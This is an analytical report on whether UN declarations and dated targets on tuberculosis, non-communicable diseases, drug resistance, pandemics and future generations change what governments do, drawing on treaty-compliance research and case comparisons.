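If dated targets had been the main cause of the progress on HIV, those in the 2018 declaration should have helped against tuberculosis too, particularly since the reporting was better than for almost any other UN promise. WHO has published a report on the disease every year since 1997, and its director-general also reports to member states every two years, according to WHO (2024). The 2023 edition of the annual report, by WHO, gives the results:

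| Target set in 2018 | Result | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Treat 40 million people, 2018–2022 | 34 million | 84 per cent |
| Treat 1.5 million people for drug-resistant tuberculosis, 2018–2022 | 825,000 | 55 per cent |
| Give 30 million people preventive treatment, 2018–2022 | 15.5 million | 52 per cent |
| Spend $13 billion a year by 2022 | $5.8 billion | 44 per cent |
| Spend $2 billion a year on research | $1.0 billion in 2021 | 50 per cent |

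COVID-19 explains some of the shortfall. Countries reported 7.1 million new diagnoses in 2019, 5.8 million in 2020 and 6.4 million in 2021. If the number had stayed at its 2019 level, about 2 million more people would have been diagnosed over those two years, a third of the gap between 34 million and 40 million. The pandemic explains less of the funding shortfall, because spending would have had to more than double to meet the target.

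The declaration set separate targets for preventive tuberculosis treatment in different groups. Health services reached 11.3 million people with HIV, nearly twice the 6 million promised, but only 2 million of the promised 20 million people aged five or over who lived with a tuberculosis patient. Both targets had the same deadline, and the same agency counted the results. People with HIV were already attending donor-funded clinics, but health workers had to seek out a patient's healthy relatives. A target seems to work much better where a funded service can take it on, and for tuberculosis that service was often the one built for HIV.

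When states met again in September 2023, they knew how badly funding for tuberculosis had fallen short. The Secretary-General's progress report, *Comprehensive review of progress towards the achievement of global tuberculosis targets* (2023), had gone to a public hearing that May. States responded with bigger targets, which included reaching 90 per cent of people who need prevention and care, licensing at least one new vaccine and closing the funding gap by 2027, according to *World leaders commit to new targets to end TB* (2023), an announcement by PAHO, WHO's office for the Americas. The yearly spending goal rose from $13 billion to $22 billion.

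Spending on tuberculosis was $5.9 billion in 2024 and had stagnated since 2020, according to WHO's *Global gains in tuberculosis response endangered by funding challenges* (2025). Shetty (2026) reported in *Global Tuberculosis Burden Declining, But Five Years Behind Schedule* that it reached $6.6 billion in 2025, 30 per cent of the goal. If it keeps growing as it has since 2022, it will be about $7 billion in 2027. Research funding was $1.2 billion in 2023, against a promised $5 billion a year by 2027, and the US National Institutes of Health alone supplied 34 per cent of it (WHO, 2025).

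Between 2015 and 2025, the rate of new tuberculosis cases fell by 14 per cent and yearly deaths fell by 35 per cent, from 1.74 million to 1.13 million. WHO's strategy had called for falls of 50 and 75 per cent. The average yearly fall was about 1.5 per cent for the case rate and 4 per cent for deaths, close to the falls of 1.6 and 4 per cent from 2024 to 2025. COVID-19 disrupted the years in between, so the comparison is crude, but there is no sign that either declaration sped up the decline.

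American funding cuts may yet reverse the decline. CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, cited estimates of 2.2 million extra deaths in 26 countries by 2030 if the United States did not restore its funding. Shetty reports that WHO found no clear harm to diagnosis or treatment in the 2025 data. That is mildly reassuring, but an untreated infection can take years to appear in the figures.

### Non-communicable diseases: targets at last, and a vote

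Heart disease, cancer, diabetes and other non-communicable diseases cause about three quarters of the world's deaths, but receive only around 2 per cent of international aid for health. When leaders first met on the subject in 2011, they set no numerical targets and asked WHO to develop some. Two years later WHO's members agreed to cut early deaths from the main diseases by 25 per cent by 2025. The risk of such a death fell by only about a tenth between 2010 and 2019, so the goal was out of reach even before the pandemic. The 2018 declaration lacked commitments on money and monitoring, and did not bring the goal within reach.

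The 2025 declaration finally sets numerical targets for 2030: 150 million fewer tobacco users, 150 million more people with their blood pressure under control and 150 million more with access to mental health care. Negotiators found it easier to agree on these targets than on a measure that would cost an industry money, and they dropped a reference to taxes on sugary drinks during the talks.

Leaders had expected to approve the declaration by consensus on 25 September 2025. The US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, rejected it at the meeting, and it went to the General Assembly, which adopted it in December by 175 votes to 2. The United States and Argentina voted against it, and Paraguay abstained. The American vote probably matters less here than it would for HIV, because most governments pay for this kind of care themselves. That also means there is no single fund or donor to take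 on the targets.

### Drug-resistant infections and the late panel

Antimicrobial resistance develops when bacteria and other microbes evolve to survive the drugs used against them. In the 2016 declaration, states promised national plans to slow it. Most countries had written one by 2023, for a total of 178 plans, but only about a tenth of countries had budgeted money for theirs. WHO's members had already agreed in 2015 to write these plans, so the declaration does not fully account for them. Between 2018 and 2023, resistance rose in more than 40 per cent of the combinations of drug and microbe that WHO tracks.

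States made more specific pledges in September 2024. They promised to cut deaths linked to resistant bacteria by 10 per cent by 2030, from a baseline of 4.95 million a year, and to raise $100 million to help countries fund their plans. An early draft included a numerical target for reducing antibiotics in farming, but the final declaration did not. The following year the United Kingdom, a longtime advocate of action on resistance, ended its Fleming Fund, which had paid for laboratories and surveillance in poorer countries. By October 2026 action was lagging far behind the commitments, according to *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting* (Fletcher, 2026).

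In the declaration, states also invited WHO, the Food and Agriculture Organization, the UN Environment Programme and the World Organisation for Animal Health to set up an independent panel of scientists in 2025, a promise that should have been easy to keep. A UN group had recommended the panel in 2019 along with two other bodies, which already exist, according to the Quadripartite Joint Secretariat on AMR's *Independent Panel for Evidence for Action against AMR (IPEA)*. The Center for Global Development's *From Evidence to Action* called the deadline ambitious.

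The four organisations missed the deadline for establishing the panel. According to Global Strategy Lab (2025), a research centre in Toronto, they were still consulting governments on a draft in November 2025. The draft provided for a decision-making committee of 30 independent experts and gave governments a less direct role than the previous version. In *Help shape the future of global AMR evidence and policy!* (2026), Global Strategy Lab still wrote that the four would establish the panel "later this year".

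This result weakens the expectation that the UN will keep promises it can carry out without parliaments. The panel needed no ratification, and it had a deadline and named organisations responsible for it. But there were four of these organisations, each answering to its own member states, and one is not part of the UN. The Assembly could only invite them to act. They also had to consult every government first and do the work "making use of existing resources", in wording quoted by ICARS, a research organisation based in Denmark. The United Nations University's *The Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial Resistance* lists sustainable funding among the things the future panel still needs to secure.

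The panel will probably exist by the end of 2027. A better test is whether it publishes a full assessment before leaders meet on the subject again in 2029.

### Pandemics and fading attention

Of the five threats, pandemics are the most like other catastrophic risks because they are rare. Governments tend to act just after a disaster. They rewrote the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on reporting outbreaks, after the SARS epidemic of 2003, and WHO created a new emergencies programme after the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16. Neither reform left the world ready for COVID-19. International aid for health then peaked at about $80 billion in 2021 and had roughly halved by 2025. Much of the money at the peak went to the COVID-19 response, so the fall overstates how much interest in preparing for the next pandemic declined. Preparation still had to compete for the smaller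 amount of aid that remained.

Leaders held their first high-level meeting on pandemic preparedness in September 2023, more than three years after COVID-19 began. Its declaration had no numerical targets for money or readiness. It also left out a standing council of heads of state on health threats, which the Independent Panel had proposed in 2021. The panel, led by former leaders Helen Clark of New Zealand and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia, had reviewed the response to COVID-19 for WHO. It judged in *The power to lead for a safer world* (2025) that the declaration "fell short of the bold targets the moment required".

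WHO opened a centre for detecting outbreaks in 2021, the World Bank launched a Pandemic Fund in 2022 with about $2 billion in early pledges, and states strengthened the International Health Regulations in 2024. The centre and the fund came before the declaration, and talks on the regulations were well under way when leaders adopted it.

The clearest commitment in the 2023 text was to meet again in 2026 for a full review, and states kept it. With days left in its session, the UN General Assembly set up the meeting in *Scope, modalities, format and organization of the high-level meeting* (2025). The Independent Panel's *The road to the 2026 UN High-Level Meeting* (2025) had asked for a date early in the week when leaders gather in New York, but the Assembly chose the Friday.

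Diplomats from Armenia and Rwanda put a final text under the silence procedure on 28 July 2026. In that draft, the United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), leaders recognise progress since 2023 but "remain concerned that the world is still insufficiently prepared". An Ebola outbreak was then spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Health Policy Watch's *Here is the ‘Final Text’ of UN Political Declaration on Pandemics* described the outbreak as the fastest on record and criticised the draft for still having no practical plan. A later version brought the next review forward from five years to three, according to Health Policy Watch's *Political Declaration on Pandemics is Modified Ahead of UN Meeting*. The outbreak, six years after COVID-19, was not enough to produce targets, though it may have helped bring the review forward.

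The declaration was supposed to be settled by consensus before the meeting, according to the United Nations' *UN High-Level Meeting on Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness and Response (PPPR)*. At the meeting on 25 September, the United States said it could not support the text, citing "divisive ideologies" and references to unfinished talks on sharing pathogens. The meeting closed without adopting a declaration. Fletcher (2026) describes other reservations in *UN Declaration On Pandemic Readiness Appears Headed For General Assembly Approval*. The European Union disliked the text's support for compulsory licences, which let a government authorise copies of a patented medicine. India insisted that the text must not prejudge the pathogen talks, and Italy objected to terms such as "infodemic management".

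The Assembly adopted the declaration on 12 October by 153 votes to 3, with Argentina, Israel and the United States against and New Zealand and Paraguay abstaining, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026). The declaration thus lacks the support of the United States, which had for years been the largest donor to global health.

The dispute over licensing and pathogens is some evidence against the strongest form of the view that declarations are just talk, since diplomats would hardly have fought over the wording if they thought it made no difference. Most of them were protecting their position in another negotiation, on a text that will bind them.

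### The binding agreement that nobody can sign yet

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after more than three years of talks. In the 2023 declaration, leaders had encouraged negotiators to finish by May 2024, a year earlier than they did. The agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding, does not yet bind any state, because states can't sign it until they have agreed an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing.

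Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens. In return, manufacturers that use the system would make 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO during a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation. Developing countries want firm guarantees that the products will arrive, while several rich countries with large drug industries want to keep obligations on companies light. In September 2026 negotiators were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover, which laboratories and databases could take part, and whom its advisory group should report to, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). Some delegations told Ramakrishnan's organisation, the Third World Network, that there was no reason to rush.

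Others are more worried, including one of the agreement's architects, who warned that month about losing momentum, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). The annex was due in May 2026, but states now aim to finish it by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

The agreement goes much further than either declaration, since no UN declaration on pandemics commits anyone to provide a fixed share of vaccines. Governments could accept the 2023 text within months because it required almost nothing of them. The agreement is taking longer because they are bargaining hard over its annex, which might require a good deal of them or their companies. The United States has left WHO, so the agreement may never cover the country with the largest drug industry.

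Even if states approve the annex in May 2027, 60 of them must ratify the Pandemic Agreement before it takes effect. WHO's tobacco treaty, which needed only 40 ratifications, took 20 months from opening for signature to entering into force. At that pace, the Pandemic Agreement would take effect in early 2029, nine years after COVID-19 began. It is unlikely to be in force when leaders review the Pact for the Future in September 2028.

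## Whether design or prior willingness explains which commitments are carried out

Governments gave both HIV and tuberculosis dated targets, responsible agencies and regular reports, yet funding grew far faster for HIV. Some other feature of the HIV texts may have made the difference, or donors may have been keener to act on HIV. Most of the cases since 1997 fit either explanation, so it helps to look at research on many agreements, including treaties.

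Campaigners and scholars mostly name seven features that should make governments follow through:

- Precision: outsiders can tell whether a government kept the promise.
- A date, after which delay becomes failure.
- A named owner, such as a UN agency or an official.
- Money that somebody has agreed to provide.
- Regular reports by governments on what they have done.
- Outside review, in which experts or other governments check those reports.
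- A domestic constituency, meaning patients, voters, companies or officials who want their own government to act and can press it to.

Negotiators can write all of these into a text except the constituency, which has to exist or form in each country.

### Why willing governments write stronger promises

According to the power view, governments already willing to carry out a commitment have no reason to resist strong design features, so these features can accompany success without causing it. Researchers call this the selection problem, and it can make design features look much more effective than they are.

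Suppose governments make 100 promises and are willing to keep 50 of them. They write strong features into 40 of the promises they are willing to keep and into 10 of the others. Suppose also that these features have no effect, so governments carry out 70 per cent of the promises they are willing to keep and 20 per cent of the rest, with or without the features.

- Strong features: 40 × 0.7 + 10 × 0.2 = 30 promises kept out of 50, or 60 per cent.
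- Weak features: 10 × 0.7 + 40 × 0.2 = 15 promises kept out of 50, or 30 per cent.

Promises with strong features look twice as successful, although design had no effect. Comparing only the promises that governments were willing to keep would show this, because 70 per cent of them are carried out with or without strong features. That comparison is difficult, however, because governments' willingness is much harder to observe than the wording of their promises.

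*Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000) distinguishes compliance, where behaviour matches a rule, from effectiveness, where the rule changed behaviour. For most of their history, the whaling treaties set total quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch, so compliance was almost perfect on paper and the quotas changed almost nothing. After the Soviet Union collapsed, its successor states met many pollution limits because their factories had stopped working.

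Los Angeles, by contrast, failed for decades to meet American air quality standards, but its air improved. In the late 1980s the city could exceed the ozone limit on 180 days a year, and the estimate for 1999 was under 60. If we counted only kept promises, we would judge the whaling quotas a success and the clean air law a failure.

States also choose design features with their own future behaviour in mind. Guzman points out in *The Design of International Agreements* that features which improve compliance do so by making a violation more damaging to the state that commits it, and that states weigh this damage before they accept them. A government that doubts it will comply therefore has good reason to refuse such features. It can stay out of a treaty altogether, but at a UN summit that works by consensus it usually stays in and bargains for weaker wording.

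Selection can also hide the benefits of an agreement's design. If negotiators add monitoring mainly where they expect cheating, states may comply less with monitored agreements than with others, even though the monitoring improves compliance.

### What studies of treaties found

The largest body of statistical evidence concerns treaties. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises a review they published with colleagues in 2022. The team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, according to Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties and combined the results of the 82 better ones.

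Only treaties on trade and finance consistently produced the effects governments intended. The team found no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Some results were the opposite of those intended. Studies of the Convention on the Rights of the Child found more child labour after countries joined, while studies of the main trade agreement of the period found less child labour.

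The researchers then compared four design features of treaties outside trade and finance: procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was associated with better results.

This counts against the design view, because most proposals for improving UN declarations concern oversight and transparency, and a non-binding declaration almost never includes sanctions. It also doesn't prove that enforcement works. Governments that accept sanctions probably expect to comply, so the selection problem applies even to the one feature that passed the test.

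The timing of the effects also has two possible explanations. Studies found the largest effects when countries signed a treaty, much smaller ones when they ratified it, and none when it came into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may change governments' behaviour through social pressure. If so, a declaration might achieve much of what a treaty does, since leaders negotiate and adopt it in the same way. But governments may also sign when they are about to change their policies anyway.

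The team converted each finding into a z-statistic, which divides an estimated effect by the uncertainty around it. A small effect in a study with a lot of data can therefore score higher than a large effect in a study with little. This makes the method better at detecting whether treaties had some effect than at measuring how much good they did. Failure to find an effect in a few dozen studies is also weaker evidence than the summary's title suggests, particularly for treaties that nobody has studied.

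Larger negotiating forums tended to produce weaker results. Poirier and Hoffman think consensus among many countries may dilute the terms, as happened to much of the Pact for the Future. But small groups often consist of countries that already agree, which could also explain the difference.

### Ambitious goals without legal force

In *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter*, Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer (2025) studied specific, ambitious goals that create no legal obligation, which are closer to summit promises. They collected 696 international environmental agreements and found a challenging objective in 371 of them. Of these, 204 had goals that were both specific and ambitious enough to include. They then excluded 111 that also set binding targets, which left 93 agreements that relied on the goal alone.

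The researchers grouped the 93 by subject, set aside small and local problems, and examined the remaining eight subjects. On five, they found no good evidence that governments had made costly changes to reach the goal. These were fisheries, plant pests, haze in South-East Asia, desertification, and climate change before the Paris Agreement of 2015. Governments did cut oil pollution from tankers, but mainly because of earlier efforts and a threat by the United States to impose its own standards.

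The remaining cases are acid rain and the ozone layer. Several European governments had already decided to cut the pollution that causes acid rain before they negotiated binding limits. The United Kingdom resisted, then changed course in the late 1980s. The agreed goal may have helped British campaigners a little, but the country also had new scientific evidence, North Sea gas and a growing Green vote.

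Ozone provides better evidence that goals influence governments. In December 1987 Britain led the opposition to a European target for phasing out CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In March 1989 it hosted a conference where governments broadly agreed that a ban should be the "ultimate objective", a phrase from the 1987 Montreal Protocol. But between those dates scientists had reported that ozone was disappearing faster than their models predicted, which may also explain the change. Benveniste and colleagues conclude that goals at most strengthened a coalition of willing governments and perhaps won over some undecided ones.

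The study's method may understate the effect of goals. The 111 agreements it excluded probably include many of the most successful, although no one could separate the effect of the goal from that of the legal duty in those cases. Several of the remaining goals are vague, such as "combat desertification", so the study is weaker evidence about numerical targets with deadlines than about broad aims. The Paris goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C may be an exception. When governments adopted it, they asked the UN's climate science panel for a report on that level of warming, and the report gave the youth climate movement a figure to campaign with.

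The World Health Organization's 2010 code on recruiting health workers, also non-binding, asked governments to restrain something many of them wanted to do. Rich countries were hiring doctors and nurses from poorer ones that had too few. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports interviews in four high-income countries, held eleven months after WHO's members adopted the code and again after four years. The rich countries still needed the staff, and both times most of the people interviewed said the code had caused no significant change in policy.

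The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, an agreement among European and North American states that Raustiala gives as an example of a non-binding text, is harder for a sceptic to explain. The Soviet Union wanted the agreement mainly because it accepted Europe's post-war borders, and did not intend to tolerate dissent. But in 1976 campaigners in Moscow formed a group to monitor the human rights promises, and Czechoslovak dissidents cited them in Charter 77 the next year. The police had broken up the Moscow group by 1982. Historians disagree about how much such groups weakened communist rule, but their governments plainly hadn't planned to give them a text to use. This is the process the growth view describes, though the people who started it suffered greatly.

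### Whether reporting and review help

*The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments* (Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff, 1998) collects 14 case studies on subjects from whaling to the dumping of nuclear waste. In these cases, the official bodies for checking compliance were typically weak or missing, according to *Compliance with Environmental Treaties* (Victor, 1997). Governments, companies, campaign groups and other organisations together did much of the checking, in networks that the researchers call "systems for implementation review". A UN text with a weak review clause may therefore get better scrutiny than it seems to provide for, if enough outsiders care about the subject.

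The case studies also offer some support for non-binding promises. Countries that wanted to go further than the binding European limits on nitrogen oxides could sign a separate, non-binding declaration. Norway joined it under pressure from its Nordic neighbours, so not every signatory was willing from the start. Even so, Victor thinks domestic pressure is probably the main reason governments adopt voluntary commitments. Governments that dislike review can also weaken it. Soviet bloc governments often supplied inaccurate data or none, and developing countries bargained for a weaker compliance procedure under the Montreal Protocol.

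In *Understanding Pledge and Review*, Raiser, Çalı and Flachsland looked at five long-running systems for reviewing states: those of the World Trade Organization, the International Monetary Fund, the International Labour Organization, the UN's human rights treaty bodies and the Human Rights Council's Universal Periodic Review. Reviews worked better when they had accurate information, enough staff, repeated meetings and practical recommendations. But the research gave little reason to think that review alone leads governments to change policy significantly. Results depended on the politics around each system.

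Raiser and colleagues also cite a laboratory experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg. Although the players were volunteers rather than governments, the experiment avoids the selection problem because the researchers set the rules, so players could not choose to be reviewed because they already meant to cooperate. Reviewing the players' voluntary pledges affected how much they promised, but often did not lead them to contribute as much as they had promised.

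In the Open Government Partnership, governments write their own plans for more openness, and independent assessors check them. The partnership tried to compare its results with those of more formal agreements. For this comparison, Raj and Foti collected information on 18 initiatives, but only seven published usable data on completion.

| Initiative | What counts as completion | Rate |
|---|---|---|
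| Clean fuels partnership: lead | A country's petrol is free of lead | 99.6 per cent |
| Endangered species trade treaty | A country meets legal and scientific requirements | 86.5 per cent |
| Money laundering task force | A country follows the task force's standards | 75.4 per cent |
| Clean fuels partnership: sulphur | A country's diesel is low in sulphur | 64.2 per cent |
| Open Government Partnership | A government carries out its own commitments | 64 per cent |
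| Oil, gas and mining transparency | A country meets the disclosure standard | 45.2 per cent |
| Aid target of 0.7 per cent | A donor reaches the target | 13.3 per cent |
| Paris Agreement | A country does enough to keep warming below 2°C | 0 per cent |

Legal force doesn't explain the ranking, since the endangered species treaty and the Paris Agreement are both binding. The clearest pattern is that governments complete easier tasks more often, though Raj and Foti call this only suggestive. Phasing out leaded petrol, for example, was easier because few companies still made it and good substitutes existed.

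The rates are not really comparable, because each initiative defines success differently. For the Paris Agreement, Benveniste and colleagues estimate that current policies would deliver about 80 per cent of the emission cuts that governments have pledged. The agreement scores about 80 per cent if success means progress towards those pledges, but zero if it means a safe climate. In the Open Government Partnership, governments had substantially completed more than half of their commitments, but only about one in five commitments had shown real results by the time assessors looked.

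Researchers in Toronto select commitments from each summit of the G20, a group of large economies, and rate whether members have complied fully, partly or not at all. Members average roughly 70 per cent. But a government can be rated fully compliant for a policy it had already planned, and one that only partly complied with every commitment would still score 50 per cent. The scores are useful for comparing members or subjects, but they don't show how much of the compliance the summits caused.

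### The disaster frameworks

In January 2005, weeks after the Indian Ocean tsunami, governments adopted the Hyogo Framework for Action, a ten-year plan to reduce losses from disasters. They did not have to ratify it, and it contained no penalties. Governments reported their own progress over four periods, which produced one of the largest public records of how states respond to a non-binding text.

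The world missed the framework's main goal, a substantial reduction in disaster losses by 2015, even though this should have been an easy case for voluntary promises. A country that strengthens its own schools against earthquakes gets most of the benefit, and it doesn't need to worry that others will cheat. Many governments reported progress on laws, plans and warning systems, but they assessed that progress themselves.

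The Sendai Framework replaced the Hyogo Framework in 2015 and runs to 2030. It has seven global targets and a much better system of measurement, so it is close to what someone who thinks design matters most would have recommended. But the targets still lack numbers, and most call only for a "substantial" change. Since 2015 the number of countries that report having a national disaster strategy has more than doubled. The framework probably influenced this planning, which governments control directly, but the increase does not show that it saved lives.

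Death rates from disasters have also fallen by about half since the decade before Sendai. But that earlier decade included the 2005 Kashmir earthquake, Cyclone Nargis in 2008 and the 2010 Haiti earthquake, which killed more than 300,000 people in total. A few very large disasters dominate the average, so the world could meet the target through luck or miss it despite good preparation. Comparing countries hit by similar storms or earthquakes before and after they improved their defences would be a fairer test.

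### The UN cases side by side

The next table covers 14 promises, using the same questions. "Money ready" means that donors or UN members were already prepared to pay when states made the promise. "Constituency" means organised pressure in several countries. The four columns on the right show how each promise did on the four tests of follow-through. Many entries are matters of judgement, and another reader might change several.

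| Promise | Number and date | Owner | Money ready | Regular review | Constituency | Formal step | Body or process works | States act | World changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO declaration, 1997 | No | No | No | No | Weak | Yes | No body | None traced | None visible |
| Millennium goal: child survival | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Some | None promised | Good statistics | Partly | Faster; cause disputed |
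| Millennium goal: sanitation | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Weak | None promised | Good statistics | Little | Hardly |
| HIV declaration, 2001 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Strong | Yes | Yes | Yes | Deaths fell later |
| Human Rights Council, 2005 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some | Yes | Partly | Disputed | Unclear |
| Peacebuilding Commission, 2005 | Date only | Yes | No | Yes | Weak | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Unclear |
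| Emergency fund, 2005 | No | No | Yes | No | Weak | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Aid of 0.7 per cent, 2005 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Some | None promised | Good statistics | A few | Missed |
| "Enemy state" deletion, 2005 | No | No | Not needed | No | Weak | No | None | No | None |
| Hyogo Framework, 2005 | Date only | Yes | No | Yes | Weak | Yes | Yes | Partly | Goal missed |
| High-level Political Forum, 2012 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Weak | Yes | Partly | Little | Unclear |
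| Sustainable Development Goals, 2015 | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Some | Yes | Partly | Little by 2021 | Mostly off track |
| Drug-resistant infections, 2016 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Weak | Yes | Partly | A few | Often worse |
| Tuberculosis declaration, 2018 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Weak | Yes | Yes | Little | Earlier trend |

Having both a number and a date made little difference in these 14 cases. Governments at least partly changed what they did in two of the six cases that had both, and in two of the other eight. Funding was more closely linked to action. Governments at least partly changed what they did in three of the four cases where money was wholly or partly ready, but in only one of the other ten.

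But money is also the design feature closest to willingness. Donors who are ready to pay have already shown that they want something done, so the result fits both explanations about equally well. Eleven of the 14 promises had some form of review, so the three without it are too few for a useful comparison.

More careful statistics wouldn't help much, because there are too few promises and they aren't independent. Even if each of the five features were only present or absent, they could combine in 32 ways, and 14 promises can cover at most 14 of those. Six of the promises date from 2005, five of them from one summit document, and the HIV and child survival programmes shared donors and some funds.

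Pairs of targets within one agreement are more informative, because the same states negotiated them and the same agency counted the results. The two targets for preventive tuberculosis treatment are one such pair, and the Millennium targets for child survival and sanitation are another. In both pairs, the results differed widely even though each target had a number and a deadline.

Schooling comes closer to a case where willingness is similar and design differs. Primary enrolment, which had a Millennium target, rose relative to secondary enrolment, which had none. This is some evidence that a target can redirect effort, though governments may have had other reasons to prefer primary schools. On balance, prior willingness seems to explain more than design about whether governments act at all. Design probably matters most once somebody is willing to pay, because it steers money and attention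 towards the outcomes used to measure progress.

### The odds for the next promised body

Leaders promised the Human Rights Council, the Peacebuilding Commission, the improved emergency fund and the High-level Political Forum, and the UN set up all four. A simple formula, the rule of succession, can estimate the chance that the next promised body will also be set up, without treating it as certain. The rule assumes that each case is independent and has the same unknown chance of success, *p*, and that before any cases are counted, every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

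After *n* successes and no failures, the estimated chance of another success is the average of *p*, weighted by how well each value predicts that record:

∫*p*ⁿ⁺¹d*p* ÷ ∫*p*ⁿd*p* = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

For four successes this gives 5/6, or about 83 per cent. The answer depends a good deal on how one counts:

- Three of the four came from the 2005 summit. If they count as one case, *n* is 2 and the estimate falls to 3/4, or 75 per cent.
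- The panel on drug-resistant infections missed its 2025 deadline. With one failure, the rule adds one to the successes and two to the total number of cases, which gives (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), or about 71 per cent.
- If that panel opens late and counts as a success, the estimate is 6/7, or about 86 per cent.

All these figures cover only promises that remained in the text after negotiations. States dropped the proposed representative for future generations before they adopted the Rio+20 text, so that post is not counted. Including every proposed body would produce a much lower figure.

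The figures also do not predict whether a new body will be useful. The formula counts only whether the UN founded each body, so it would still give 83 per cent if all four had done nothing since. On the third test, whether states changed what they do, only the emergency fund clearly succeeded. One success in four cases gives (1 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 33 per cent. That estimate is fragile, because a fifth case would raise it to 43 per cent if it succeeded or lower it to 29 per cent if it failed.

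## Pledges on future generations and catastrophic risk

The 2024 summit texts include pledges about people not yet born and about global catastrophic risk, the risk of an event that would seriously harm humanity worldwide. Few earlier UN pledges resemble these. The closest are UNESCO's 1997 declaration and the pledges on pandemics, and there is little sign that either changed what governments do.

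### What leaders promised in 2024

Near the start of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), leaders warn of "rising catastrophic and existential risks", the latter being risks that threaten humanity's survival. None of the Pact's 56 actions deals with such risks as a group. Separate actions cover nuclear weapons and the misuse of new technologies, and the Global Digital Compact led to two UN bodies on AI. The nearest thing to a general commitment is Action 54, on "complex global shocks", which leaders define as events that severely harm a significant proportion of countries and people and affect several sectors at once.

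The United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) has 10 principles, 13 commitments and 9 actions. In it, leaders define future generations as those that do not yet exist, but most of the commitments concern subjects such as migration, gender equality and health care, on which governments had already made promises to people alive today.

The table lists the main provisions. Leaders named no sum of money for any of them.

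| Provision | Who must act | Date | Can outsiders check it? | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' review of the Pact | General Assembly | September 2028 | Yes | Not yet due |
| Assembly meeting and report on the Declaration | General Assembly, Secretary-General | 2028–29 session | Yes | Not yet due |
| Measures of progress beyond GDP | Secretary-General, expert group | By September 2026 | Yes | Delivered |
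| Envoy for future generations | Secretary-General | None | Yes | On hold |
| Response to complex global shocks | Secretary-General | None | Hardly | Internal paper |
| Foresight across the UN | UN agencies | None | Hardly | Network of officials, late |
| Long-term planning and impact assessments | Each government | None | Partly | Some examples, mostly older |
| Investment in preparing for shocks | Each government | None | Hardly | No common record |
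| A world free of nuclear weapons | States | None | Yes, but no interim targets | Nuclear powers are modernising |

The only provisions with dates are meetings, reports and one expert group. Investment in preparing for shocks would probably do the most to reduce catastrophic risk, but it has no date or numerical target.

Leaders asked the Secretary-General to appoint an expert group that would propose indicators to complement gross domestic product, and to present the results by September 2026. The group delivered its proposal within a year, and governments have started talks on it, according to IISD (2026). This fits the design view, since the request on global shocks had no deadline and has produced much less. But the new indicators might influence which countries qualify for development finance, so some governments had a direct interest in seeing the work finished.

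### How the emergency platform became a request to consider approaches

Guterres had wanted much more on global shocks. He proposed an Emergency Platform, which he described in a United Nations policy brief as a set of protocols that could be activated in a crisis, rather than a standing body. A draft of the Pact called for developing such protocols, which the United States welcomed, according to statements collected by Global Policy Forum (2024). Before the summit, the Stimson Center's *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* warned that even an agreed text would leave open who could trigger the platform and who would pay for it.

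In the final text, leaders only ask the Secretary-General to "consider approaches" to strengthening the UN's response, within existing authorities and in consultation with states. They also stress national consent and respect for the mandates of existing bodies. This suggests some governments worried about giving the Secretary-General new authority in an emergency. They are less likely to have objected to the cost, because protocols are cheap.

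UN staff set up an internal task team and wrote a short paper in the first half of 2025. Consultations with states were to follow at the end of that year, according to the United Nations' *Action 54(a)*, an entry in the Pact's public tracker that lists no later milestone. Since then, a crisis in the Strait of Hormuz has caused roughly the kind of shock leaders described. Deputy Secretary-General Amina Mohammed said at the Assembly's stocktake of the Pact in July 2026 that it had disrupted supplies of energy, food and fertiliser. IISD's account of the meeting does not mention any new UN arrangement for dealing with the crisis.

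### The declarations of 1997 and 2024 compared

| | UNESCO, 1997 | Declaration on Future Generations, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted by | Member states at UNESCO's General Conference | Leaders at a UN summit |
| Human survival | Strive to ensure the "perpetuation of humankind" | No equivalent commitment |
| Technology | Progress should not endanger the survival of humans or other species | Use the benefits and reduce the risks |
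| Looking ahead | Consider the consequences of major projects beforehand | Promote impact assessments, risk analysis and foresight |
| UN's task | Spread the text and raise awareness | Help states that ask, and report once |
| Review | None | One Assembly meeting |
| Money | None | None |

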